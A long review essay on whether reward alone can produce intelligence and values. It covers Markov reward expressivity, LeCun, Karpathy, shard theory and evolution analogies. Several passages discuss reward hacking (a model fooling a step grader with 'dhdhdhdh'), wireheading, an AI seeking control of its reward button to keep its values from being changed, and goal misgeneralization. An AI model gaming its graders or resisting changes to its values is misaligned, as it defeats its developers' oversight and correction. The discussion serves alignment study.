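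Critics are right to distinguish reward from prediction error, but the distinction weakens the case for a single reward less than they suggest. Reward is one of the terms in the error, so a single error signal would be some evidence for a single reward. An animal can also change how much it values one thing relative to another while its reward remains a single number, because a reward function can take hunger as an input. The critics' stronger objection is that if evolution had to build many separate aims into that number, "maximize reward" leaves out most of what explains an animal's behavior.

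Vamplew and colleagues grant that an agent with one overall reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution, "selecting" only for reproduction, produced animals with separate drives. But they think it more practical to design the separate rewards directly. They also find the pebble collector alarming because it closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes every available resource. Silver and colleagues present the collector's growing powers as good news and don't say what reward would make such an agent safe.

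### A task that no Markov reward can express

The debate about single numbers also concerns Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own hypothesis in a footnote. Their hypothesis requires only that some rewards produce intelligence, whereas the reward hypothesis requires a suitable reward for every goal.

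Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the older idea mathematically. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a reward function. The function is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on what Bob did earlier. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no such reward function.

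Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. To make it concrete, suppose that a robot alternates between rooms A and B and in each room either turns on a lamp or leaves the room dark. Its choice doesn't affect which room comes next, and Alice wants it to light exactly one room. Let a₁ be everything the robot earns in total, after discounting, from lighting room A on its visits there, and a₀ what it earns from leaving A dark. Define b₁ and b₀ in the same way for room B. The four policies have these values:

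| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light A only | Yes | a₁ + b₀ |
| Light B only | Yes | a₀ + b₁ |
| Light both | No | a₁ + b₁ |
| Light neither | No | a₀ + b₀ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Both acceptable policies therefore can't be better than both unacceptable ones, because their total would then be larger. Suppose Alice sets a₁ = 3 and b₀ = 2, with the other two at 0. Lighting only A is then worth 5, but lighting only B is worth 0, less than either unacceptable policy. If she requires the acceptable policies to be equally good and no policy to be better, all four tie.

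The right action in room B depends on what the robot does in room A, and the reward function can't take that into account. In a similar example from Abel and colleagues, the task is to keep moving in one direction on a grid, and any of the four directions will do. A reward that depends only on position and action cannot favour consistency itself.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They also found efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or report that none exists, but these algorithms need a description of the environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that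 works in all of them, so Alice may have to know which environment Bob will be in.

Using more than one reward number can help. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proves that for any given set of deterministic policies, there is a list of Markov rewards that characterizes it. In the lamp example, Alice could use one number for lamps lit and another for rooms left dark, and require a minimum of each. This supports Vamplew and colleagues, although a list needs a rule for combining or limiting its entries, and that rule specifies part of the task.

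### When a goal fits a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

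| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Justice and mercy, for someone who finds them incomparable |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves the preference between them unchanged | Maximizing speed while keeping average energy use under a limit |
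| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety that no gain in speed can ever outweigh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Lighting exactly one of two rooms |

The fifth axiom is the new one, and it makes the reward Markov. When all five hold, there is a utility u, a reward r and a discount factor γ such that, for any step t followed by a history h,

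u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here the discount may vary from step to step. If the same step t is added to the start of two histories, its reward cancels out of the comparison, and the difference in utility between them shrinks or stays the same but never changes sign.

The lamp task violates this. If the robot lights room A, Alice wants room B dark, and if it leaves A dark, she wants B lit. What the robot does in room A reverses her preference about room B, and a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can solve the problem. If the robot's state in room B includes what it did in room A, the reward can be 1 for doing the opposite.

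The first four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward that depends on the entire history, because the reward at each step can be the change in utility that step brings. But an agent or designer with limited memory might be unable to compute it. The impossibility that Abel and colleagues found therefore comes mostly from limits on the information the reward function can use. Giving the function more of the history would not help with Vamplew and colleagues' strict rankings, because those violate continuity.

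Bowling and colleagues don't claim that every goal satisfies the axioms, so they neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, but they do provide a way to locate the disagreement. A critic who thinks that one number can't capture some goal must say which axiom the goal breaks, and a defender must say why a sensible goal wouldn't break it. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the classical axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

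These results do little to weaken the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues. Even if some goals cannot be expressed as rewards, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could still become intelligent. The results matter more to anyone who hopes to use reward to make an intelligent machine do what people want.

### Rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton took up that problem four years later in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which argues that AI systems have nearly exhausted the best human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and must now learn mainly from what happens when they act. Their leading example is DeepMind's AlphaProof. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human work, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International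 Mathematical Olympiad.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn in one long stream, as animals do, instead of in short conversations. They also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure the consequences of an action. An expert who scores a cake recipe before anyone bakes it gives a prejudgement, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward. An agent that learns only from prejudgements can't discover good ideas that its judges don't appreciate.

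Silver and Sutton are more cautious about relying on a single reward than the 2021 paper was. They cite the argument that one signal may be enough for broad intelligence, but concede that this doesn't seem to suit an AI that people can steer towards any goal. They propose a neural network that sets the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number. The user's reported satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

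The choice of reward hardly mattered for making the pebble collector intelligent, but it matters a great deal for making an assistant useful. The plan also assumes that users' reported satisfaction reflects what they care about, even when a capable agent can influence what they report. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticized the proposal for leaving the alignment problem unsolved.

### Sutton against language models

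In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models mimic people and don't work out for themselves what to do. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against what happens. Sutton thinks a language model has no comparable standard. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word was its goal, Sutton replied that this doesn't count because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

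Patel's main objection was that developers can train a language model on human text first and then use RL to improve it. He pointed out that models had already reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and argued that they surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that they could have a goal in mathematics, but considered it a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works. He also cited his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he observed that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He said that starting from human text is not necessarily a mistake in principle, but that in practice researchers who do so get locked into that approach.

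Sutton's claim about lock-in is weaker than the point about feedback. He was speculating about researchers' psychology, and developers have since made a lot of progress with the approach Patel described. A model that learns from the results of running its own code also has the kind of check Sutton said was missing, at least during training.

Sutton's other evidence came from animals. He said psychologists know of basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. Patel objected that people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to what people share with other animals. If we understood a squirrel, he said, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He was relying on studies of behaviour, as he and his co-authors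 had with their squirrel example in 2021, and the exchange was about behaviour rather than neural signals.

### Two companies in 2026

Both men have since founded companies on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Three of the six people who joined as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer and says it wants to build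 "superlearners". Investors take the conjecture seriously, but their investment is not evidence that it is true.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data, which developers generate to train models when human data run short, "a big mistake". They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will always need correcting, so it must never stop learning. They hope to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

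## The case that most learning is prediction, not reward

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks reward teaches a learner far less than Sutton and Silver suppose. In a 2016 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, he compared intelligence to a cake. Reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. The icing was supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each example. The cake was unsupervised learning, in which a machine must find structure in raw data without answers or rewards. LeCun (2019) renamed this layer self-supervised learning. In the keynote's abstract, *Predictive Learning*, he argued that people and animals get their common sense by watching the world and acting in it, and that machines would need predictive models for both planning and reinforcement learning.

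The comparison is based on how much information a learner receives from each example. LeCun (2017) estimated a few bits for some examples in RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per example in supervised learning, and millions in unsupervised learning. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label that picks one of 1,000 kinds of objects therefore carries about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A colour video frame of 500 by 500 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, is 6 million bits, and a machine that predicts the next frame can check its guess against all of them. LeCun warned that these were "unreliable bits". He also wrote that the cake analogy was not a jab at RL, which his own laboratory at Facebook worked on.

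*Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (Peng, 2019) describes how the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel replied with a cherry cake and a technique called hindsight experience replay. Suppose a robot should push a block to the left corner of a table but pushes it to the middle. Ordinary RL records a failure. Hindsight experience replay treats the middle as the goal and records a success, so the robot learns something about pushing blocks from every attempt. This gets more out of RL, but the extra information comes from observing where the block ended up, so the reply supports part of LeCun's point.

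### A learned model and a fixed cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) turned the view that most learning is prediction into a design for a machine. Most of what the machine learns goes into a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the machine acted. To address the problem of unreliable bits, the model predicts an abstract summary of the future that leaves out details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

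The design still contains something like reward. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module that produces a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent. Engineers set this part in advance, and training cannot change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion. He wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent can't drift into bad behaviour by changing what it finds uncomfortable.

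With the signs reversed, LeCun's intrinsic cost is a reward function and his critic is a value function, which TD learning could train. He differs from Sutton mainly in how much the agent has to learn from the reward. Suppose a driver nears a junction where another car ought to stop, and the driver's world model gives a 2 per cent chance that it won't. If a crash has a cost of 100 and slowing down has a cost of 1, driving on has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the driver slows down. The driver can work this out without ever having crashed. Almost all the knowledge this takes is about how cars and other drivers behave, rather than what is good or bad.

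### Counting bits per connection

Geoffrey Hinton has used a similar argument about the brain. In *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, he notes that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and live for about 10⁹ seconds, which leaves about 10⁵ connections to set in every second of life. He uses these figures to explain why neurons might send noisy signals, but in the same slides he says that most of the information in a trained network's connections comes from modelling its inputs, and that labels only adjust the result. In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he concludes that because the human system for recognizing objects has about a trillion synapses, a machine that rivals it will have to learn useful features from unlabelled examples.

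Labelled examples are too scarce to account for most learning. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes a program that needed more than 10 million of them to answer questions about images. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to get that many.

Rewards can be scarcer still. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides, on average, this many bits:

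H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A reward that signals only success or failure provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average, which happens when the probability of success is 0.5. If only 3 attempts in 100 succeed, the average falls to 0.19 bits, so 100 attempts provide about 19 bits.

One bit per attempt understates the information in the dopamine theory's signal, because TD errors are graded and arrive continually. Suppose, generously, that the brain can distinguish eight sizes of error (3 bits) ten times a second. The table compares that rate with one success or failure per minute, and with sensory input at a million bits per second, which is the low end of LeCun's estimate if one example arrives each second.

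| Source of information | Most bits per second | Most bits in 10⁹ seconds | Bits per connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One success or failure a minute | 0.017 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 0.00000017 |
| Graded error, ten times a second | 30 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0003 |
| Sensory input | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10 |

A graded, continual error signal carries nearly 2,000 times as much information as the occasional success or failure, but that is still only 30 bits a second for 100,000 connections. The varied dopamine neurons that Dabney and colleagues found would add some information, but even a hundred fully independent error signals would total only 3,000 bits a second. Real ones can't be fully independent because they respond to the same rewards.

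### What the count leaves out

The weakest step is the assumption that every connection needs its own supply of information. Hinton himself gave a reason to doubt it in AIhub's 2022 interview *What is AI?*. He treated each eye fixation as one training example, which gives a person perhaps 10 billion examples and at least 10,000 synapses for each. He then trained a network with roughly that ratio, about half a billion adjustable connections for 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it worked. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, so the labels supplied about 200,000 bits in total, or 0.0004 per connection. That is close to the table's figure for a graded reward error.

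So the shortage of bits doesn't prove that reward is too weak to train a brain. But recognizing digits is easy, and Hinton's network used backpropagation, which calculates separately how each connection should change. A dopamine signal broadcast to millions of connections doesn't provide a separate correction for each one.

The count also treats information that reaches a learner as if the learner kept it. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel offered a calculation for Llama 3, a language model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each parameter, or adjustable connection, takes 16 bits, the version with 70 billion parameters has room for about 0.07 bits per token, so most of the training text left almost no trace. Prediction still provides more information than reward on this measure. Learning to predict a worked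 solution of 5,000 tokens could leave up to 350 bits in the model, while a grade of right or wrong supplies at most 1.

Some bits also matter more than others. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's example of two language models. One guesses at random between "he" and "she", and the other always gets the pronoun right. Their average prediction errors differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, but the better model has learned something about who is who in the text. A few bits of reward might matter just as much. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of about a million, so a person who already has many skills needs little feedback to find the right one. Reward could therefore have a large effect on what someone does even if it contributes very little to what they know.

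### Three kinds of learning in one brain

If reward supplies so little information, the role of the dopamine system needs explaining. In *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, Doya (1999) proposed that these three parts of the brain specialize in different kinds of learning.

| Part of the brain | Kind of learning | What guides it | Main job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
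| Cerebral cortex | Unsupervised | Patterns in the input | Representing the state of the world and the body |
| Cerebellum | Supervised | A separate error for each output | Predicting the results of actions |
| Basal ganglia | Reinforcement | One reward prediction error, carried by dopamine | Judging situations and choosing actions |

The evidence for each part is different. In the cerebellum, each large neuron called a Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 ordinary inputs and a single "climbing fibre". The climbing fibre's activity reflects errors in movement, such as an image slipping across the retina, and when it fires together with an ordinary input, that input's connection weakens. In the cortex, neurons in visual areas come to respond to particular edges and colours depending on what the animal has seen. For the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the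 substantia nigra, Doya relied on the dopamine recordings and on experiments in which dopamine release strengthened connections from the cortex that would otherwise have weakened.

Doya's equations also show how a single error can change many connections by different amounts. Each connection changes in proportion to the TD error multiplied by the activity that has just passed through it. With an error of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.5, connections with activity of 1, 0.5 and 0 change by 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The differences come entirely from the activity, which the cortex supplies. If the cortex represents a light and a passing noise separately, the basal ganglia can learn over many trials that only the light predicts juice, but reward cannot separate the two at a connection where the cortex has mixed them. Doya therefore says that RL needs a suitable representation of the situation to work efficiently.

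He also described a way to choose actions that resembles LeCun's later design. The animal considers an action, its cerebellum and cortex predict the resulting state, and its basal ganglia calculate the TD error that would follow. If that error is good enough, the animal acts. In this scheme, dopamine evaluates predictions that other systems have learned to make.

Doya's division between regions was too neat. He assumed that the cerebellum and basal ganglia had no direct anatomical connections and shared information through the cortex. *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018) reviews evidence that the two regions are connected below the cortex, and other neuroscientists have linked the cerebellum to reward. But LeCun's argument requires only that some powerful learning isn't driven by reward, not that each kind of learning has its own region. Experiments in which animals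 learn their way around a maze without reward suggest that such learning exists. Everything Schultz and colleagues reported about dopamine is compatible with the view that most of the brain's knowledge comes from learning that reward doesn't drive.

### Preferred observations instead of reward

Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward signal. The agent has a model of what causes its observations, and the theory represents its preferences among those observations as probabilities. An animal that prefers warmth assigns a high probability to feeling warm and acts to make that happen. Any observation can be more or less preferred, so a reward such as juice has no special status.

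The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. In one common form,

G = −(expected log of the preferred probability) − (expected information gain)

Suppose an animal gives juice a preferred probability of 0.9 and no juice 0.1. It knows that the left lever gives juice 80 per cent of the time. The right lever gives juice either always or never, and the animal thinks these equally likely. With natural logarithms, the first term is −(0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1) = 0.54 for the left lever and −(0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1) = 1.20 for the right. Pulling the left lever would teach the animal nothing new, but pulling the right one would show whether it always or never gives juice, and that information is worth ln 2 = 0.69. G is 0.54 for the left lever and 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51 for the right, so the animal tries the right lever because its G is lower.

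A reward maximizer with only one pull would choose the left lever. With many pulls left, it might also start with the right one, because it could keep using that lever if it proved rewarding. Active inference makes curiosity part of the goal even when the agent has no later use for what it learns.

Replacing reward with preferred observations is partly a change of notation. If a designer makes each observation's preferred probability proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward, the log of that probability equals the reward plus a constant, and the first term becomes the expected reward with its sign reversed. Something still has to set the preferences, and in animals that would largely be the genome. The theory's researchers have also not agreed on a definition of expected free energy. The theory does strengthen the case for prediction, because it shows that an agent can seek food competently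 while nearly all its learning goes into a model of the world. But a theory without a reward signal still has to explain why dopamine neurons respond to juice as they do.

### Karpathy on how people learn

In the interview with Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, said that people hardly use RL for intellectual tasks. He thought they used it mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. Patel gave the example of a woman who starts a business and finds out ten years later whether it has succeeded. By then she has learned a great deal without relying on that one final result to strengthen or weaken everything she did.

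Karpathy mainly objected to how developers train language models with RL. A model might make 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and get the right answer in three. Training then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including any wrong turns the model recovered from. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts and, after solving the problem, would think about which parts had gone well.

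Karpathy's criticism of learning from final results alone is a good one, but it doesn't show that people don't use RL. If dopamine carries a TD error, the brain can learn before the final result arrives, which avoids the worst of the problem he described. His point about review is harder to answer, because a person who works out why a step failed learns much more than that the step was bad.

Developers have tried to give models more feedback by having another language model grade each step of a solution. The extra feedback helps only if it is accurate, and Karpathy said that such graders are easy to fool. In one case, the model being trained suddenly seemed to have solved every problem, but its answers trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader scored as perfect. This is an example of reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

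Karpathy still saw a use for RL. It lets a model improve on problems with checkable answers without copying human solutions, and the model may find solutions that no person would. He thought a model had to learn good representations first. His own early project at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, failed because it almost never stumbled on a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

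In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Karpathy about how people learn. He thinks they do use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks, because assuming this helps him predict their behavior and his own. That is a personal impression, but Karpathy's view is not much better supported.

Karpathy also pointed out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which neither reward nor prediction during its lifetime could have taught it. Zador makes the same objection to LeCun's cake, arguing that even unsupervised learning isn't enough because animals rely on innate structure. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or roughly one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so it can contain rules for building and training a brain but can't list every connection. Human babies are also far more helpless at birth than zebras. *Helpless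 infants are learning a foundation model* argues that they use this period to learn a general model of the world, as a language model does before developers train it for particular tasks. Brain imaging shows that even infants' higher cognitive systems are already processing what they see and hear.

LeCun has used recent talks and interviews to call for an alternative to large language models, according to a profile published with a recording of his *Learning World Models* (2018). These models are the greatest success so far of the self-supervised learning he championed, so his objection is to what they learn to predict. Most of them learn mainly by predicting text, and he wants machines to predict the world.

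## The case that reward shapes values without becoming their target

Even if a learner gets most of its knowledge from prediction, reward may still determine what it uses that knowledge for. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that training an agent on reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. Many people expect that it will, and Turner recalls still believing this after finishing a PhD on the theory of RL.

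Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A diner of this kind would give up the pizza to keep the reward that pizza normally triggers. Such an agent would be prone to wireheading, or manipulating the reward signal itself instead of pursuing what the signal was meant to track.

Turner claims that agents trained by deep RL will not come to care mainly about their reward signal. He also claims that reward changes the agent during training and that a reward function isn't a measure of how good outcomes are. A designer who gives a robot 1 point for putting trash in a bin is strengthening whatever in the robot led to the tidying, not telling it that a tidy room is worth 1 point.

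### How reward changes a policy

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which reward adjusts the policy directly and the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of the world. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, changes the policy after an action by

Δθ = α·R·∇log π(a|s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move those numbers to make the action more likely. R is the reward and α is the learning rate. A reward of 10 moves the numbers in the same direction as a reward of 1, but ten times as far, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged.

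Reward appears in the training rule but need not appear in the policy. In a robot trained to tidy, the policy turns camera images into movements, while a separate program computes the reward and updates the policy. The policy might come to represent reward if that improved its choice of actions, but the training rule doesn't require it. After training, the designer can delete the reward function and the robot will keep tidying.

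Suppose the robot can bin the trash for a reward of 1, wander off for 0, or press the button its trainers use to give reward, which yields 10. The policy stores one number for each action and converts the numbers into probabilities, which start at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. With α at 1, the update raises the chosen action's number by R × (1 − its probability) and lowers each other action's number by R × that action's probability. After the robot bins some trash, the number for binning goes up by 0.5 and the number for the button goes down by 0.01.

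| Action the robot takes | Reward | New chance of binning | New chance of wandering | New chance of pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bins the trash | 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.009 |
| Wanders off | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.010 |
| Presses the button | 10 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | above 0.9999 |

As long as the robot never presses the button, the largest available reward has no effect on it, and each success at binning makes a press slightly less likely. A single press would undo this, so the argument depends on how likely the robot is to reach the button while exploring. A robot with only three options would probably press it eventually. But if reaching the button took ten particular moves in a row, each with a probability of 1 per cent, random exploration would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

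Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world. In value iteration, a classic method, the computer repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent goes to get it. Turner expects no capable agent to explore by trying everything at least once, because such an agent would soon kill itself.

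A clever robot might also discover the button by reasoning. Turner expects such a robot to foresee that pressing the button would make it start pressing buttons and leaving trash on the floor. If it cares about binning trash, it has a reason not to press. He recommends keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict this effect, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

This reply assumes that the robot already cares where trash ends up in the future, and a robot with only habits would have no such reason to refuse. Refusing also doesn't make the robot safe. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, a computer scientist who worked with him on these ideas, as saying that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

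### The baby and the juice

Turner and Pope thought people were the most useful evidence about what learning from reward does to a mind. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, proposes an account of how people get their values. It assumes that the genome leaves most of the cortex to be filled in by learning. On this account, the brain uses self-supervised learning to predict its inputs, much as LeCun supposes, and RL to learn what to do. The innate reward function is simple. It might respond to sugar on the tongue when the body is hungry, but it can't refer directly to anything the brain has to learn about first.

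The central example is a baby who happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The sugar triggers reward, and the brain strengthens whatever just led to the sip. At this stage the baby has no model of the room, so it learns something close to a reflex to reach for a pouch when one is in the middle of its view.

Later, self-supervised learning gives the baby a rough model of its surroundings, including things it can't see. One day, when the model includes a juice pouch behind the baby, the baby happens to turn around. Its old reflex then leads it to reach for the juice and drink. Reward now strengthens turning around when there is juice behind, as well as reaching for juice in front. After many such episodes, the baby has a collection of tendencies that steer it towards juice in different circumstances. Turner and Pope call this collection a "shard". Reward built the juice shard,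 but once the child can plan, the shard favours plans that the child expects to lead to juice.

The same process is supposed to produce more mature values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person for whom seeing a friend smile triggers reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over years of repetition, this creates a friendship shard that influences the person's decisions when friends are around. On this view, a person's values are many such influences, each active only in some contexts.

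The dopamine theory supplies the kind of mechanism this account needs. It also suggests that prediction error, rather than reward itself, drives the changes in values. Many RL programs work this way, using the TD error δ in place of R in the policy update. Once the child fully expects the juice, δ is zero and the juice shard stops changing. Established values would then be fairly stable.

But the recordings can't show that the monkeys learned to want the juice itself. The same bursts could have strengthened a desire for its sweet taste, or for the feeling that came with it. Turner himself thinks, in a footnote, that most people offered pizza without any pleasure or the pleasure without any pizza would take the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, they would be choosing as reward optimizers do. The experiments that separate pleasure from dopamine weaken this objection, and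 Turner says he doesn't think pleasure and prediction error are the same. Even so, his example suggests that people care about some inner states as well as about friends and food.

The baby story omits some influences on learning that psychologists know about. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address "top-down" influences, which are the effects of a person's existing beliefs and goals on what they learn from an event. Because of these influences, a value learned in one setting may spread to others more readily than a set of separate shards would suggest.

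### A lifetime or an evolutionary history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much darker lesson from the human case, but they compare AI training with evolution. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter uses evolution to attack the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped by leading them to nourishing food. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when technology advanced, people invented Oreos and Doritos. This turned a small gap between what people pursued and what evolution had selected for into a large one.

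AI researchers call the corresponding failure goal misgeneralization. In new situations, a system competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) summarizes the argument as the claim that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind helps little in predicting what it will want in other situations, just as nobody could have foreseen that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

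Turner could accept much of this. He himself uses evolution to counter the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't think about it, so selecting for something doesn't always produce a mind that aims at it. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* also says both sides agree that a model trained on a reward need not aim to maximize that reward, or even know what it is. They disagree about how closely a developer can shape the goal that does emerge.

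Pope thinks evolution is the wrong place to look for an answer. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he challenges the expectation that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods for controlling it fail, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. Evolution adjusts genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns on its own. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned dies with it, but human culture preserved some of what people learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

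AI developers instead put most of their computing power into one long run that adjusts the model directly, and they keep the result.

| Process | What it adjusts | What guides it | What lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | Genomes | Survival and reproduction | The genome |
| Learning in a lifetime | Connections in one brain | Innate reward and prediction errors | What culture passes on |
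| Training an AI model | The model's parameters | Reward and prediction errors | The trained model |

Pope applies this to values too. A person today has a new brain that learns from modern surroundings, not one that evolution fully trained on the savannah and then released into a world with ice cream. He therefore regards ancient and modern people as two "training runs" on different data, so comparing them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, also from 2023, he disputes the ice cream example for similar reasons, arguing that people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their reward circuits responded. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to reward a model for bad behavior and then find that it repeats that behavior.

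This is a good answer to the claim that people's values changed unpredictably after training. It is less effective against the broader worry that a learner might satisfy a reward in ways its designer didn't intend. In this analogy, the genome is like a programmer who writes a reward function. It rewarded sweetness because sweet things were usually nourishing, and learners in a richer world pursued the sweetness. A human programmer can choose a reward more carefully than natural selection did, and can correct it during training, but still has to anticipate how a capable learner might satisfy it.

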